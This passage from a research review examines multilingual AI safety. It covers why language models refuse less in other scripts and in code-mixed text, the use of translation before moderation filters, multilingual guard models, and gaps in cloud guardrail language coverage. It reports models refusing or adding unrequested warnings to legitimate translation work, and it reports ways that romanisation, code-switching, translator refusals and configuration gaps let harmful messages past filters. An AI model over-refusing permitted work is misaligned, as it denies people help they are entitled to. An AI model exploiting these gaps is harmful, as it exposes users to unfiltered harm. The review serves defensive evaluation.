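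The causal experiments are the strongest evidence that languages partly share a refusal mechanism. A signal too weak to trigger this mechanism explains many failures in languages the model understands fairly well. It explains failures less well when the model barely understands the request, as with most of the small models Dahir tested in Somali.

### Script changes and code-switching

Ifebi and colleagues propose that romanisation weakens refusal by destroying the representation of harm before it can reach the refusal mechanism, and that code-switching weakens it by disrupting how the model identifies the language and routes the text. But they inferred both explanations from refusal rates. Their activation measurements cover only ordinary translations, and they did not check whether probes could still detect harm in romanised or code-switched prompts.

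Other research casts doubt on the explanation for romanisation. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of transliteration, reports experiments in which models encoded concepts the same way in native and romanised script. Gurgurov and colleagues compared the two scripts in Hindi and Arabic sentences, using models that included the Llama and Aya models from *Minionese*. In Llama, activations for the two scripts were hard to tell apart in early layers and clearly different only in later ones. Aziz and colleagues found that removing the harm direction affected Llama most at layer 10, before most of that separation. A harm signal should therefore remain in romanised text at that layer, at least if the text is clean.

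Gurgurov and colleagues also found that models have specific components that affect which script they write in. When they copied the activity of five such components from a Devanagari run into a romanised one, Llama's output switched to Devanagari every time. This is causal evidence that the components affect the answer's script, but the experiment didn't involve harmful requests or refusals. It remains plausible that refusal weakens because models misunderstand romanised text, which Kabir and colleagues saw signs of in two models, rather than because of a failure specific to safety.

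Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* that code-switching weakens refusal because harmful words lose influence over the model's reply. They tested three small models on prompts that mixed English with one of ten other languages and estimated how much each word affected the reply. When the English prompt got a harmless reply but the mixed version got a harmful one, harmful words had much less influence in the mixed version. In one Hindi example, the word for "damage" had an influence of 0.33, compared with 0.92 for its English counterpart.

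This doesn't show that the loss of influence caused the harmful reply. The method measures each word's effect on the text the model wrote, and the two texts compared here were a safe reply and a harmful one. A word could seem less influential because the reply had changed.

Banerjee and colleagues came closer to a causal test by translating only selected words. Mistral gave harmful answers 64% of the time with fully mixed Bengali prompts, and 28% of the time when the researchers translated only the most toxic word of the English prompt. Translating less toxic words had a larger effect, which suggests that the surrounding sentence helps the model recognise harmful intent.

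That conflicts with the results from Zhou and colleagues and from *Minionese*, where translating the harmful words themselves weakened refusal. The studies used different models and scoring, so comparing them doesn't show which words matter most. None of them tested whether disrupted language identification causes the failures.

### What each account predicts for translating first

For each of the proposed causes, translating into English should help a model that refuses reliably in English, but which other fixes should work depends on the cause.

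| Proposed cause | Effect of translating first | What else should work |
|---|---|---|
| The model detects harm, but the signal is too weak to trigger refusal | Raises the signal above the threshold | A lower threshold for that language |
| The language barely connects to the English refusal mechanism | Gives the request access to that mechanism | Little, without more training in the language |
| The model separates harmful and harmless prompts poorly | Improves refusal and may reduce over-refusal | Better separation in the original language |
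| The tokeniser breaks words into too many pieces | Reduces the number of pieces | Any rewriting that produces fewer pieces |

A successful trial of translating first would therefore not show which explanation is right. Adjusting the detector for one language is a more informative test. When Aziz and colleagues added examples from the target language to their classifier, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests widened in 17 of 18 model-language combinations. This supports the weak-signal explanation and means some models might refuse more reliably without translation.

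The benefit also depends on how much of the request's meaning the translation preserves. In the two-number example, a faithful English translation would raise the Swahili request's projection from 0.8 to about 1.4. A vague one might raise it only to 0.9, and the model would still answer. None of these studies measured where machine-translated English falls along the refusal direction.

Reasoning in English isn't enough to make a model refuse every harmful request in another language. When Sarvam received requests in Indian languages, 90% to 95% of the characters in its reasoning were basic Latin, and Kompella and Mahajan describe it as deliberating in English. It still complied with some of the harmful requests. Translating requests into English first might work better, because the model would process English from its first layer, but Kompella and Mahajan didn't test this.

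In all of these accounts, English is the language with the strongest safeguards, so none of them explains why Zhang and colleagues found some models to be less safe in English than in Bengali or Swahili.

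## Should a moderation filter read a translation?

An operator whose moderation filter works only in English can translate messages into English before filtering them. In tests on social media posts, this usually works better than running a ready-made filter on the original text when that filter wasn't trained on posts of that kind. A filter trained on very similar posts usually does at least as well without translation. Translation also adds a way to fail, because the translator may refuse to translate a harmful message, and then the filter never reads it.

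### How translate-then-classify works

Researchers call this method translate-then-classify. The system identifies the language of each message, then sends English messages straight to the filter and the rest to a translator, which may be a dedicated translation model or a general language model prompted to translate. The filter scores how likely the English text is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator, the system flags the original message.

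A filter that reads the original avoids translation mistakes, but training one takes many labelled messages in each language, and for many languages nobody has collected them. Translating messages into English lets a team use a filter trained on far more labelled data, and the team has one filter to update instead of dozens when its rules change.

### A comparison in 17 languages

In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on ten public datasets covering 17 languages. People wrote all the posts, and annotators labelled each one as toxic (insulting, abusive or hateful) or not. The results may not fully carry over to a chatbot's filter, which also has to catch politely worded requests for dangerous help.

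Bell and colleagues ran 27 pipelines, each consisting of a classifier with or without a translator in front of it. They used five translators (GPT-4o, three smaller language models and NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model) and nine classifiers. Eight of the classifiers were small models that give each post a toxicity score. The ninth was a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which answered "toxic" or "not toxic".

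The main measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic post higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is no better than guessing). AUC doesn't depend on the operator's threshold, so it is a fair way to compare classifiers, but it doesn't measure how many toxic posts a filter would miss at the threshold in use.

Bell and colleagues compared the best translation pipeline with the best classifier that read the original text and was trained on other data. The pipeline did better in 13 of 16 languages. They then compared the pipeline with classifiers trained on a separate portion of the same dataset, which were available for only seven languages. The pipeline did better in three of them.

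| Language | Original text, classifier trained on the same dataset | Original text, classifier trained on other data | English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.88 | not tested | 0.99 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Italian | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Translation won in three of the seven languages, tied to two decimal places in French and Italian, and was only 0.01 behind in Spanish. It clearly lost only in Russian. The test favours the trained classifiers, since a real service's messages would rarely resemble the training data as closely as the test messages did.

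Four of translation's 13 wins (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) have no practical value, because both methods scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Both methods also scored below 0.5 in Hebrew and Hindi. Translation won in nine of the other ten languages, with the biggest gain in Ukrainian (from 0.64 to 0.85). The exception was Levantine Arabic, which scored 0.92 in the original and 0.89 in translation.

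The comparison also favored translation because Bell and colleagues reported the best of 20 combinations for each language, pairing five translators with four classifiers that accept English, while only a few classifiers could read any given language directly. When the researchers used the same classifier for both methods, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, although they could still pick the best translator. Translation's advantage therefore seems real but somewhat overstated. The Amharic score, the highest in the study, is surprising because it came from a small translator and Amharic has the least web text of the 17 languages.

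### Why the benefit depends on the filter

Bell and colleagues used the same English classifier for all translations and the same multilingual classifier for all originals to find out where translation helps most. The gain from translating rose with translation quality and with the amount of web text in the language, which ranged from about 280,000 documents in Amharic to 605 million in Russian.

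With Llama as the judge, they found nearly the opposite. Translating first helped only slightly overall, but it improved accuracy in six of the seven low-resource languages. Both results can be true because the gain from translating is the difference between two scores, and either score can vary by language. These invented scores show how.

| Filter | Language | Original | Translation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
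| Small classifier | Widely used | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Small classifier | Low-resource | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Language-model judge | Widely used | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Language-model judge | Low-resource | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

Both filters score lower on translations from the low-resource language because those translations are worse. The small classifier isn't very good at classifying originals in either language, so how much it gains from translation depends mostly on the translation's quality. The judge already classifies originals in the widely used language well, so translating them helps little. In the low-resource language, it does barely better than guessing on originals, so even a poor translation helps.

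Llama both translated and judged the posts in this test, so it could turn a post into usable English more reliably than it could judge the post in the original language. Bell and colleagues conclude that the ability to translate extends to more languages than the ability to recognise toxicity. Even when given translations, Llama did worse than a small English classifier in six of the seven low-resource languages. However, a stronger judge than Llama-3.1-8B may need the translation less.

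### When the translator refuses

Many products now use a general language model as their translator, and the model may refuse to translate an abusive post because it treats the request as harmful. The filter then checks the refusal instead of a translation, finds nothing harmful in it, and lets the post through.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes how the company used language models to translate training examples for a filter. One model refused in Swahili, and software that searched for English refusal phrases missed it, so the refusal entered the data with a "harmless" label. The company now compares the meaning of each translation with a set of standard refusals. Real refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 for similarity and ordinary content between 0.40 and 0.61, which leaves a wide gap for a threshold. The same check could run in a live service.

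How often translators refuse depends on the model and the text. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B refused to translate one set of French social media posts 3% of the time with a plain instruction and 8% with added style rules, including one to keep profanity. An instruction meant to preserve a message's warning signs can therefore make the translator refuse more often. The target language can matter too. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that an older model translated an English sentence about an exploding apartment into Polish, but a safety mechanism blocked the Czech version.

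*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 100 of the most disturbing passages from Swiss criminal rulings. Refusal rates for translation ranged from zero for Qwen3 to 7.0% for GPT-OSS. Some models translated the passage but added a content warning. Gemma 4 did this in 26.5% of translations overall and 41.2% of those into English, the language most filters need. If a filter reads the warning as part of the message, it might flag a neutral court document because of a word like "horrific" in the warning.

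These passages are far more disturbing than most user messages, so ordinary traffic should trigger fewer refusals. But a translator is most likely to refuse the worst messages, which are the ones a moderation filter exists to catch. Refusals also affect other work with harmful text. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine language models refused between 3% and 32% of requests to rewrite hate speech politely.

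In Bell and colleagues' tests, Llama refused translation requests far more often in Thai than in any other language, and less than 1% of the time in eight languages, including Amharic and Tamil. These low rates may reflect poor recognition of toxic text, since Llama also refuses fewer harmful requests in many low-resource languages. Low refusal rates are convenient for a moderation filter that reads translations, provided the translations are still accurate.

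### Training the translator to translate

Bell and colleagues trained Llama further on TowerBlocks, a public collection of translation examples, and refusals fell in every language. Annotators checked small samples of posts in five languages that the original model appeared to have refused to translate, and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. They also found that software for detecting refusals can be wrong. All the flagged Thai and German cases were real refusals, but only 40% of the Levantine Arabic ones were.

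The extra training raised the AUC in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly languages with plenty of web text. In some low-resource languages, toxicity detection got worse. Fewer refusals therefore don't guarantee a better filter, because the translations that replace them also have to be good.

A team can use different translators for different languages. GPT-4o was the best translator for nine of the 17 languages, including Spanish, Arabic and Thai. The ordinary version of Llama was best for six, including Amharic and Hindi, and the retrained version was best for the other two, Turkish and Hebrew. These differences may be small or due to chance, particularly in the languages where no pipeline beat guessing, so a team would need to confirm them on its own messages.

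### How losses add up

Recall is the share of harmful messages that a system flags. In translate-then-classify, a harmful message has to pass three steps before the system can flag it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the translator translates 98% of harmful messages, that 85% of those translations keep the harmful meaning, and that the filter flags 90% of the translations that keep it. If the filter flags none of the others, then

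recall = 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.75

Out of 1,000 harmful messages, the translator refuses 20 and loses the meaning of 147, and the filter misses another 83, so the pipeline catches 750. A test of the filter on English text alone would have given a recall of 90%. A filter that reads the original would do better than the whole pipeline if it caught more than 75%, even if its recall were well below the English filter's 90%.

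Mistranslation lowers recall the most in this example. Sending every refused message to a human reviewer would raise recall only to about 77%, while preserving the meaning of 95% of translated messages would raise it to about 84%.

However, the 98% has to be measured on harmful messages. Suppose a team looks at 1,000 messages from ordinary traffic, 50 of them harmful, and finds that the translator refused 20. The overall refusal rate is 2%, but if all 20 refused messages were harmful, only 30 of the 50 harmful messages, or 60%, reached the filter. With the other two figures unchanged, recall would be 0.60 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 46%.

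### X-Guard

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built X-Guard, a complete system of this kind for 132 languages. A routing component sends English text straight to the safety model and everything else to a translator. The safety model, which has about 3 billion parameters, writes a short assessment of the English text before labelling it safe or unsafe.

The translator is a version of mBART-50, a dedicated translation model that originally covered about 50 languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that such models had seen little harmful text in training, so they trained this one further on translations of harmful and harmless replies. Unlike many chat models, it wasn't trained to refuse, so it should avoid most of the refusal problem.

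Translation quality was a much bigger obstacle. The researchers tested the system on 500 English texts and their translations into the other languages.

| Measure | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 97.2% | 70.4% |
| Unsafe texts flagged | 96% | 65% |
| Safe texts wrongly flagged | 1% | 23% |

About 55% of the texts in the other languages were unsafe, so a filter that flagged every text would have been right 55% of the time. The system lost much of its ability to detect harm and raised many more false alarms. An operator can't fix both problems by moving the threshold, because a threshold that flags more unsafe texts also flags more safe ones.

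The test translates each text out of English and back again, so some errors may come from the first translation. A real user's message needs only one translation, but it is likely to contain slang and misspellings that these texts lack. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to failures of their translator and describe X-Guard as a proof of concept.

Llama Guard 3, a larger filter from Meta, reads the original text. X-Guard was more accurate than Llama Guard 3 in German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai, and less accurate in French, Italian and Spanish. In French, X-Guard scored 70.4% and Llama Guard 3 scored 87.2%. Good translators exist for French, so that result probably reflects a weakness in X-Guard's translator more than a limit of filtering translations.

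X-Guard did better than Llama Guard on text that mixed languages. The researchers wrote 100 prompts, each combining questions in several of five languages, including Nepali, Arabic and Vietnamese. Half of the prompts contained a harmful question, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. X-Guard labelled 83% correctly and Llama Guard 62%. The gap between the two is too large to put down to chance, but Llama Guard doesn't officially support any of the five languages.

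The prompts also changed language between questions, and X-Guard is designed to translate each part separately. That would be harder when a speaker mixes two languages within a clause. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation errors are a particular problem for code-mixed and dialect text. The 83% therefore may not apply to a message that blends Hindi and English in one sentence.

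### Insults that translation softens or creates

Toxic language is harder to translate than most text because much of its force depends on local usage. When a slur has no English equivalent, the translator has to choose between a literal meaning, a milder insult and the original word, which an English filter may not recognise. In examples from *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), Google Translate turned a Spanish exclamation meaning roughly "What shitty people!" into "What bad people!", and translated strong insults in both Spanish and Urdu as "jerk". A literal translation can also fail, as when a classifier treated an Urdu sentence meaning "You are a donkey" as neutral.

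The study attributes about a fifth of 126 Spanish errors to unclear translations. Its results table lists 306 errors for the best Spanish model, so the proportion is only a rough guide. The examples are more useful because they show that a translation can be reasonable for a human reader and still remove what the filter needs.

Language models can soften insults when translating, without being asked to. Nishimwe and colleagues found that Gemma 2 tended to replace profanity with gentler words, for example turning a vulgar French complaint about being woken up into "a rough awakening". When they told it to preserve profanity, it sometimes added swear words that weren't in the original. Such an instruction could therefore help a moderation filter miss fewer insults but also make harmless posts look abusive.

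Dedicated translation models can also add insults. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) found toxicity that was absent from the source in 0% to 5% of translations, depending on the language. The problem was worst in translations into low-resource languages, and it was more common when the output depended only weakly on the source text, a sign of hallucination. The rate may be lower for translation into English. The finding matters more for a chatbot's replies, which the product may translate out of English after the filter has checked them.

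*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) measured how often translation changes a moderation decision. Five language models labelled several thousand Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then labelled their own English translations of them. The share of posts whose label changed ranged from 15.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 31.6% for Qwen-2.5.

A model labelled between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts as harmful in English translation but not in the original Urdu. The study counts these as harm that the model missed in Urdu, which is an argument for translating. But this measure doesn't compare the labels with human judgements, so some of the posts may have been harmless until the translation made them sound abusive.

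The choice of translator also affected the results. In a sample of 125 posts, labels changed for 12.0% to 15.2% of posts with Google Translate and 19.2% to 24.8% with NLLB-200. A service that switches translators may therefore make different moderation decisions even if its filter stays the same.

Checking translations automatically is hardest in the languages where mistakes are most likely. HaloGuard used a second language model to reject translations that had softened a harmful request. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks and human review had found accurate. HaloGuard switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

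### Where translating is worth the cost

Translation can help most when a filter works well in English but poorly in the user's language. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on prompts in ten African languages and on English versions of the same prompts. In the African languages, nearly half of the specialised filters scored 53.1% or lower on F1, a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms. Filters that were better at recognising unsafe intent often had larger performance gaps between English and the African languages.

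The English prompts in that study were the originals, so a real translator would close only part of the gap. It would probably do worst on insults that exist only in Hausa or Wolof, which the study's prompts leave out because they were first written in English.

An operator has to weigh the benefits of translation against an extra model call for every message, the delay it causes and a new source of errors. Bell and colleagues also warn that translation could widen the gap between languages, since it helped their small classifiers most in the languages that already had the most resources. Average accuracy might rise while users of a low-resource language saw little improvement.

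Bell and colleagues recommend translate-then-classify as a strong first choice for a team without labelled messages in a language, particularly where translation quality is high. A team with labelled messages from its own service can train a filter to read the original. This approach did about as well or better in most of the researchers' tests, and it can't fail because a translator refused. Other options are a filter trained on many languages, or two filters that check both the original and the translation.

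## How well do filters that read the original language work?

The best multilingual filters score within a few points of their English results in many other languages, including some they weren't trained on. But developers test them mostly on machine-translated text, and some filters do much worse on text that people wrote in those languages. Companies that use a cloud provider's filter also have to check which languages it supports, because two filters in the same product can support different ones.

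### Four ways to build a multilingual filter

Labelled harmful messages are scarce in most languages, so developers usually start with English examples. The simplest method is to translate the examples and keep the original labels. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) used this method in *PolyGuard* to build a filter for 17 languages. They combined 1.47 million machine-translated examples with about 430,000 from real conversations between people and chatbots. On the project's own test set, the best version had an F1 score of 87.1 out of 100 for recognising harmful requests, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3.

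Copying the English labels works only if the translation is as harmful as the original. Kumar and colleagues had three people check each of 50 examples per language. The checkers often disagreed about what was harmful, but their majority judgment of a translation nearly always matched that of the English.

Another method relies on similarities between languages. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, started with XLM-R, a small model trained on text in 100 languages. They translated the same prompts into all 100, averaged the model's internal representations of the prompts in each language, and sorted the languages into eight groups by how close those averages were. They then trained the filter on one or two well-resourced languages from each group, 13 in total, and expected it to work in the rest.

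On translated tests, the larger version of CREST averaged 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 low-resource languages it hadn't been trained on. Training on a related language worked nearly as well as training on the language itself. A filter trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, while one trained on Assamese scored 84.7.

Translated examples can still be about American life. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA tried to fix this in *CultureGuard*. One language model picked out the English examples tied to a particular culture, and another rewrote them for the target culture, changing names, places, festivals and the groups that jokes are about. Four models then labelled each rewritten example, and the team kept it only if the majority label matched the original. Finally, the team translated the examples into eight languages with Google Translate,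 which they chose partly because, unlike language models, it doesn't refuse to translate harmful text.

Joshi and colleagues added these steps one at a time, so we can see how much each one helped.

| Training data | Average F1 on seven tests |
|---|---|
| English only | 63.3 |
| English and plain translations | 80.0 |
| The same, with cultural rewriting | 81.0 |
| The same, with synthetic attack prompts and quality filtering | 82.4 |

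Most of the improvement came from plain translation, and cultural rewriting added only about one point. On the culture-specific prompts in the project's own test set, rewriting raised the score from 93.0 to 94.8. The model rewrote the examples in English, so it couldn't supply local slang or insults. It also sometimes returned an example unchanged.

Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) trained a filter, MrGuard, to explain its reasoning before giving a label. They used about 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, then added harder versions containing slang and local references. On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts, MrGuard scored 91.0 in its five training languages and 86.9 in three others. Llama Guard 3 scored about 46 in both groups.

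Reasoning may help a filter work in new languages. Like MrGuard, GuardReasoner explains its verdicts, but it was trained only on English data. It still beat Llama Guard 3 in every comparison in the study. The two filters had different training data, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Writing an explanation also takes time, and the explanation may be wrong. Another model judged 81% to 93% of MrGuard's explanatory sentences to be sound, depending on the language.

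Whatever the method, the training data need harmless examples as well as harmful ones in every language. *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that if a language appears mainly in attack prompts, a filter may learn to treat the language as a warning sign and block ordinary users who write in it. The HaloGuard training data therefore include both harmful and harmless examples in each of the 46 languages.

### Machine-translated test data

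CREST's non-English scores all come from machine-translated versions of six English test sets. The CultureGuard test set went through the same adaptation and translation process as its training data, and GPT-4o translated PolyGuard's test set. These tests show whether a filter recognises harm in text translated from English, which may differ from what a Thai or Hausa speaker would write.

A comparison in the PolyGuard study shows that the choice of test matters. Kumar and colleagues trained some versions of the filter only on translations and others only on real conversations. They scored each version on their own translated test set and on existing English and multilingual datasets compiled by the company Patronus AI.

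| Base model and training data | Translated test set (F1) | Patronus collections (share of harm caught) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, translations only | 85.0 | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5, real conversations only | 64.7 | 82.3% |
| Ministral, translations only | 84.3 | 77.1% |
| Ministral, real conversations only | 63.1 | 85.8% |

The versions trained on translations did much better on the translated test but worse on the other collections. Their lead is partly because the translated training and test sets come from the same English source. A third, smaller model did better with translations on both tests, so training on real conversations doesn't always help.

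Results are worse on text written by native speakers. The main PolyGuard model caught only 46% of the toxic posts in a collection of Thai tweets, although Thai is one of its 17 languages. Llama Guard 3 caught 12%. Both filters are designed mainly to detect dangerous requests, so their criteria may differ from those the annotators used to label tweets as toxic. Even so, an operator who relied on PolyGuard's results on translated tests would overestimate how well it works on Thai social media.

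CREST had a similar problem with Cultural Kaleidoscope, a natively collected set of culturally sensitive material. The larger version of CREST scored 56.8, about 30 points below its English average on the other tests. Bansal and Mishra themselves cite this result as evidence of the limits of machine-translated data.

Human checks of these filters may depend on translation too. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two filters' verdicts on model replies with human labels, using 50 prompts in each of four languages. One filter agreed with the humans 100% of the time in Korean and 70% in Swahili. The other agreed 88% of the time in Korean and 64% in Swahili. The labellers read every reply in a Korean translation by GPT-5, so translation errors may explain some of the disagreement in Swahili.

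Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. On a multilingual test called XSafety, Llama Guard 3 scored about 26 outside English in the PolyGuard study, 41 on average in the CultureGuard study and 61 to 62 in the MrGuard study. The studies covered different languages, and the PolyGuard study relabelled the prompts automatically.

### Southeast Asian languages

In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation service in English and nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Thai, Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Chinese. They translated about 29,600 English prompts with Google Translate. The table shows the share of harmful prompts each filter caught, excluding prompts designed to trick a model.

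| Filter | English | Nine other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 58.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | about 45% | about 45% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 59.7% | 29.4% |

In languages other than English, OpenAI's service lost half its ability to detect harm, while the larger Llama Guard lost about a sixth. Their weakness was missed harm, since more than 90% of the messages they flagged across the whole test were harmful. A low false-alarm rate can therefore be misleading in a language that a filter handles poorly. The smaller Llama Guard worked about as well in the other languages as in English but raised many false alarms.

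Shan and colleagues then built their own filter, SEALGuard, by training a Southeast Asian language model on 5% of the prompts. It caught 97% of the harmful prompts in the test portion, and the training raised the model's F1 score from 26 to 98.

That jump probably exaggerates how well SEALGuard would work in a product. Its training and test prompts come from the same collection, in which the safe and unsafe prompts come from different English datasets, so the filter could partly have learned to tell the datasets apart by style. Llama Guard and OpenAI's service did not have this advantage. They missed about 40% of the harmful prompts even in English, which suggests that the collection uses a different definition of harm. The drop between languages is therefore better evidence than SEALGuard's lead.

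Filters tested on African languages show the same bias towards English. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), every model family used as a filter did best when everything was in English.

### Code-switched text

Yang and colleagues also tested filters on harmful requests that GPT-4 had assembled from versions of the same request in several languages.

| Filter | English (F1) | Code-switched (F1) |
|---|---|---|
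| MrGuard | 98.2 | 96.7 |
| GuardReasoner | 95.4 | 93.0 |
| WildGuard | 95.2 | 81.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.7 | 77.1 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.7 | 45.6 |

Scores fell most for WildGuard and Aegis 2.0, which were trained on English data and don't write out their reasoning. In the PolyGuard study, which used similar prompts, the main PolyGuard model fell from 94.1 to 88.6 and OpenAI's service from 82.8 to 74.2.

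These results are encouraging for the stronger filters, but the prompts come from MultiJail, which contains only harmful requests. The test therefore can't measure false alarms, and a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

Kumar and colleagues also used a test set that includes harmless text. PolyGuard scored 87.9 on the English version, 85.1 on a code-switched version and 83.0 on a full translation. Mixing languages may lower the score less than full translation does because some English remains, as with some of the refusal results. But software mixed the languages in both tests, and neither covers romanised Hindi or the shortened spellings people use on their phones.

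### What cloud customers get

Many companies rent a filter instead of training one. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a set of filters called Bedrock Guardrails. Its *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that they are "ineffective with languages that aren't supported". In the Classic tier, one of two that customers can choose, the content filter covers only English, French and Spanish. The Standard tier's list of supported languages has more than 80 entries, but it counts some languages twice because they appear in two scripts.

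AWS has tuned and tested the filter for 17 of the languages on the list, including Hindi and Arabic. It has tested the filter in the rest, such as Swahili and Bengali, but hasn't tuned it for them. The list includes no accuracy figures, so a customer can't tell how much worse the filter works in the untuned languages.

Coverage also differs between filters in the same product. The content filter screens for general kinds of harm, while the denied-topics filter blocks subjects that the customer describes.

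| Bedrock filter | Hindi | Romanised Hindi | Swahili | Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter, Standard tier | Tuned and tested | Not listed | Tested | Not listed |
| Denied topics, Standard tier | Tuned and tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Sensitive information | Tuned and tested | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Blocked words | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

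The missing entry for romanised Hindi could affect most of a service's users. On the Indian maternal health service that Khullar and colleagues studied, 83% of Hindi messages were in Latin letters. A company running such a service might see "Hindi" on the list and assume that the content filter covers its users. It could instead describe some harms as denied topics, but it would have to write and test the descriptions itself.

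Google's equivalent, Model Armor, checks each message without the rest of the conversation, and customers have to turn on its multi-language detection, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list nine languages in which Google has tested the main filters: English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, German, Mandarin Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The filters may work in other languages, but the quality can vary. The notes for March 2026 mention improvements to the translation process for non-English requests, so Model Armor seems to rely at least partly on translating requests before checking them.

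Until February 2026, Model Armor skipped a message if the customer had specified one language and the software detected another. A product that set the language once per session could therefore have let messages through unchecked when users switched languages. Model Armor now uses the customer's setting instead of detecting the language. It checks the message even if the setting is wrong, but evaluates it as the wrong language.

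Rules about where data may go can reduce coverage further. Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* lists eight countries, including India, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom, where Model Armor offers fewer features if a customer requires all processing to stay in the country. In regions with limited support, the filters for harmful content and for attempts to trick the model work only in English, according to Google Cloud's *feature availability by region*. An Indian hospital that keeps patients' messages in India could therefore lose Hindi filtering. Since August 2026, customers have been able to let Google process messages elsewhere.

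AWS customers may face a similar choice. The Standard tier can send text to another AWS region for processing, according to *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*. A customer that can't allow this may have to use the Classic tier, which supports three languages.

Independent tests are a better guide to the performance of OpenAI's moderation service than a list of languages. Shan and colleagues measured a drop, and Kumar and colleagues also found that the service's score on MultiJail fell from 82.6 in English to 66.9 in other languages. The score of Google's text-moderation service, a separate product from Model Armor, fell only from 83.1 to 80.9. Both studies date from 2025, so newer versions may do better.

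### When the model speaks a language that the filter doesn't

A chatbot can hold a conversation in Somali even if its filter has never been tested in Somali. The filter still returns a verdict on every message, usually "safe", and the operator gets no warning that the verdict is nearly meaningless. Because the filter flags so few of these messages, an operator reading the logs may conclude that people writing in Somali rarely send harmful ones.

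In the MrGuard study, Aegis 2.0, a filter trained only on English, scored 86.7 on MultiJail in English and 19.1 in three languages outside MrGuard's training data. If every MultiJail request counts as harmful, those scores mean it caught about 77% of requests in English and 11% in the other languages.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in every language and the filter checks the rest. With those catch rates, 2.3% of harmful requests would get past both safeguards in English (0.10 × 0.23) and 8.9% in the other languages (0.10 × 0.89). If the model refused only 60% in the other languages, the figure there would be about 36%. This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, but both tend to be weak in languages with little data, and a request that gets past one may well get past the other.

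The mismatch is less dangerous when the model reliably refuses harmful requests. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026 and found that the gap in unsafe answers between low-resource and high-resource languages had largely closed for the leading models. An operator using a small open model depends much more on the filter and has more reason to check its coverage.

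### Asylum questions in English and Farsi

Some newer filters let operators write their own safety policy, so operators must also choose the policy's language. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai test that combined projects by Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani, examined how such filters handle replies to refugees and asylum seekers. The team wrote 30 scenarios in English and prepared identical Farsi versions, which a person checked. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small answered all 60. Three filters then scored every answer twice, once against an English policy and once against the same policy in Farsi.

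FlowJudge and Glider scored answers on five-point scales, and the third filter, which ran on GPT-5-nano, gave a pass or a fail. The two policies had the same meaning, so their language should have made no difference. The table shows how often the policy's language changed the verdict on an answer. For FlowJudge and Glider, a changed verdict means a difference of at least two points.

| Filter | Gemini's answers | GPT-4o's answers | Mistral's answers |
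|---|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Glider | 36% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10% | 13% | 21% |

FlowJudge's consistency is limited evidence of its accuracy, because it gave nearly everything a high score. A Farsi-speaking member of the team also rated the answers and found those from GPT-4o and Mistral worse in Farsi than in English. With the English policy, FlowJudge scored both models higher in Farsi. It gave Mistral's answers an average of 4.65 in Farsi and 4.20 in English, while the human rater gave them 3.55 and 4.10. An operator relying on FlowJudge would have concluded that Farsi speakers were getting better answers than English speakers.

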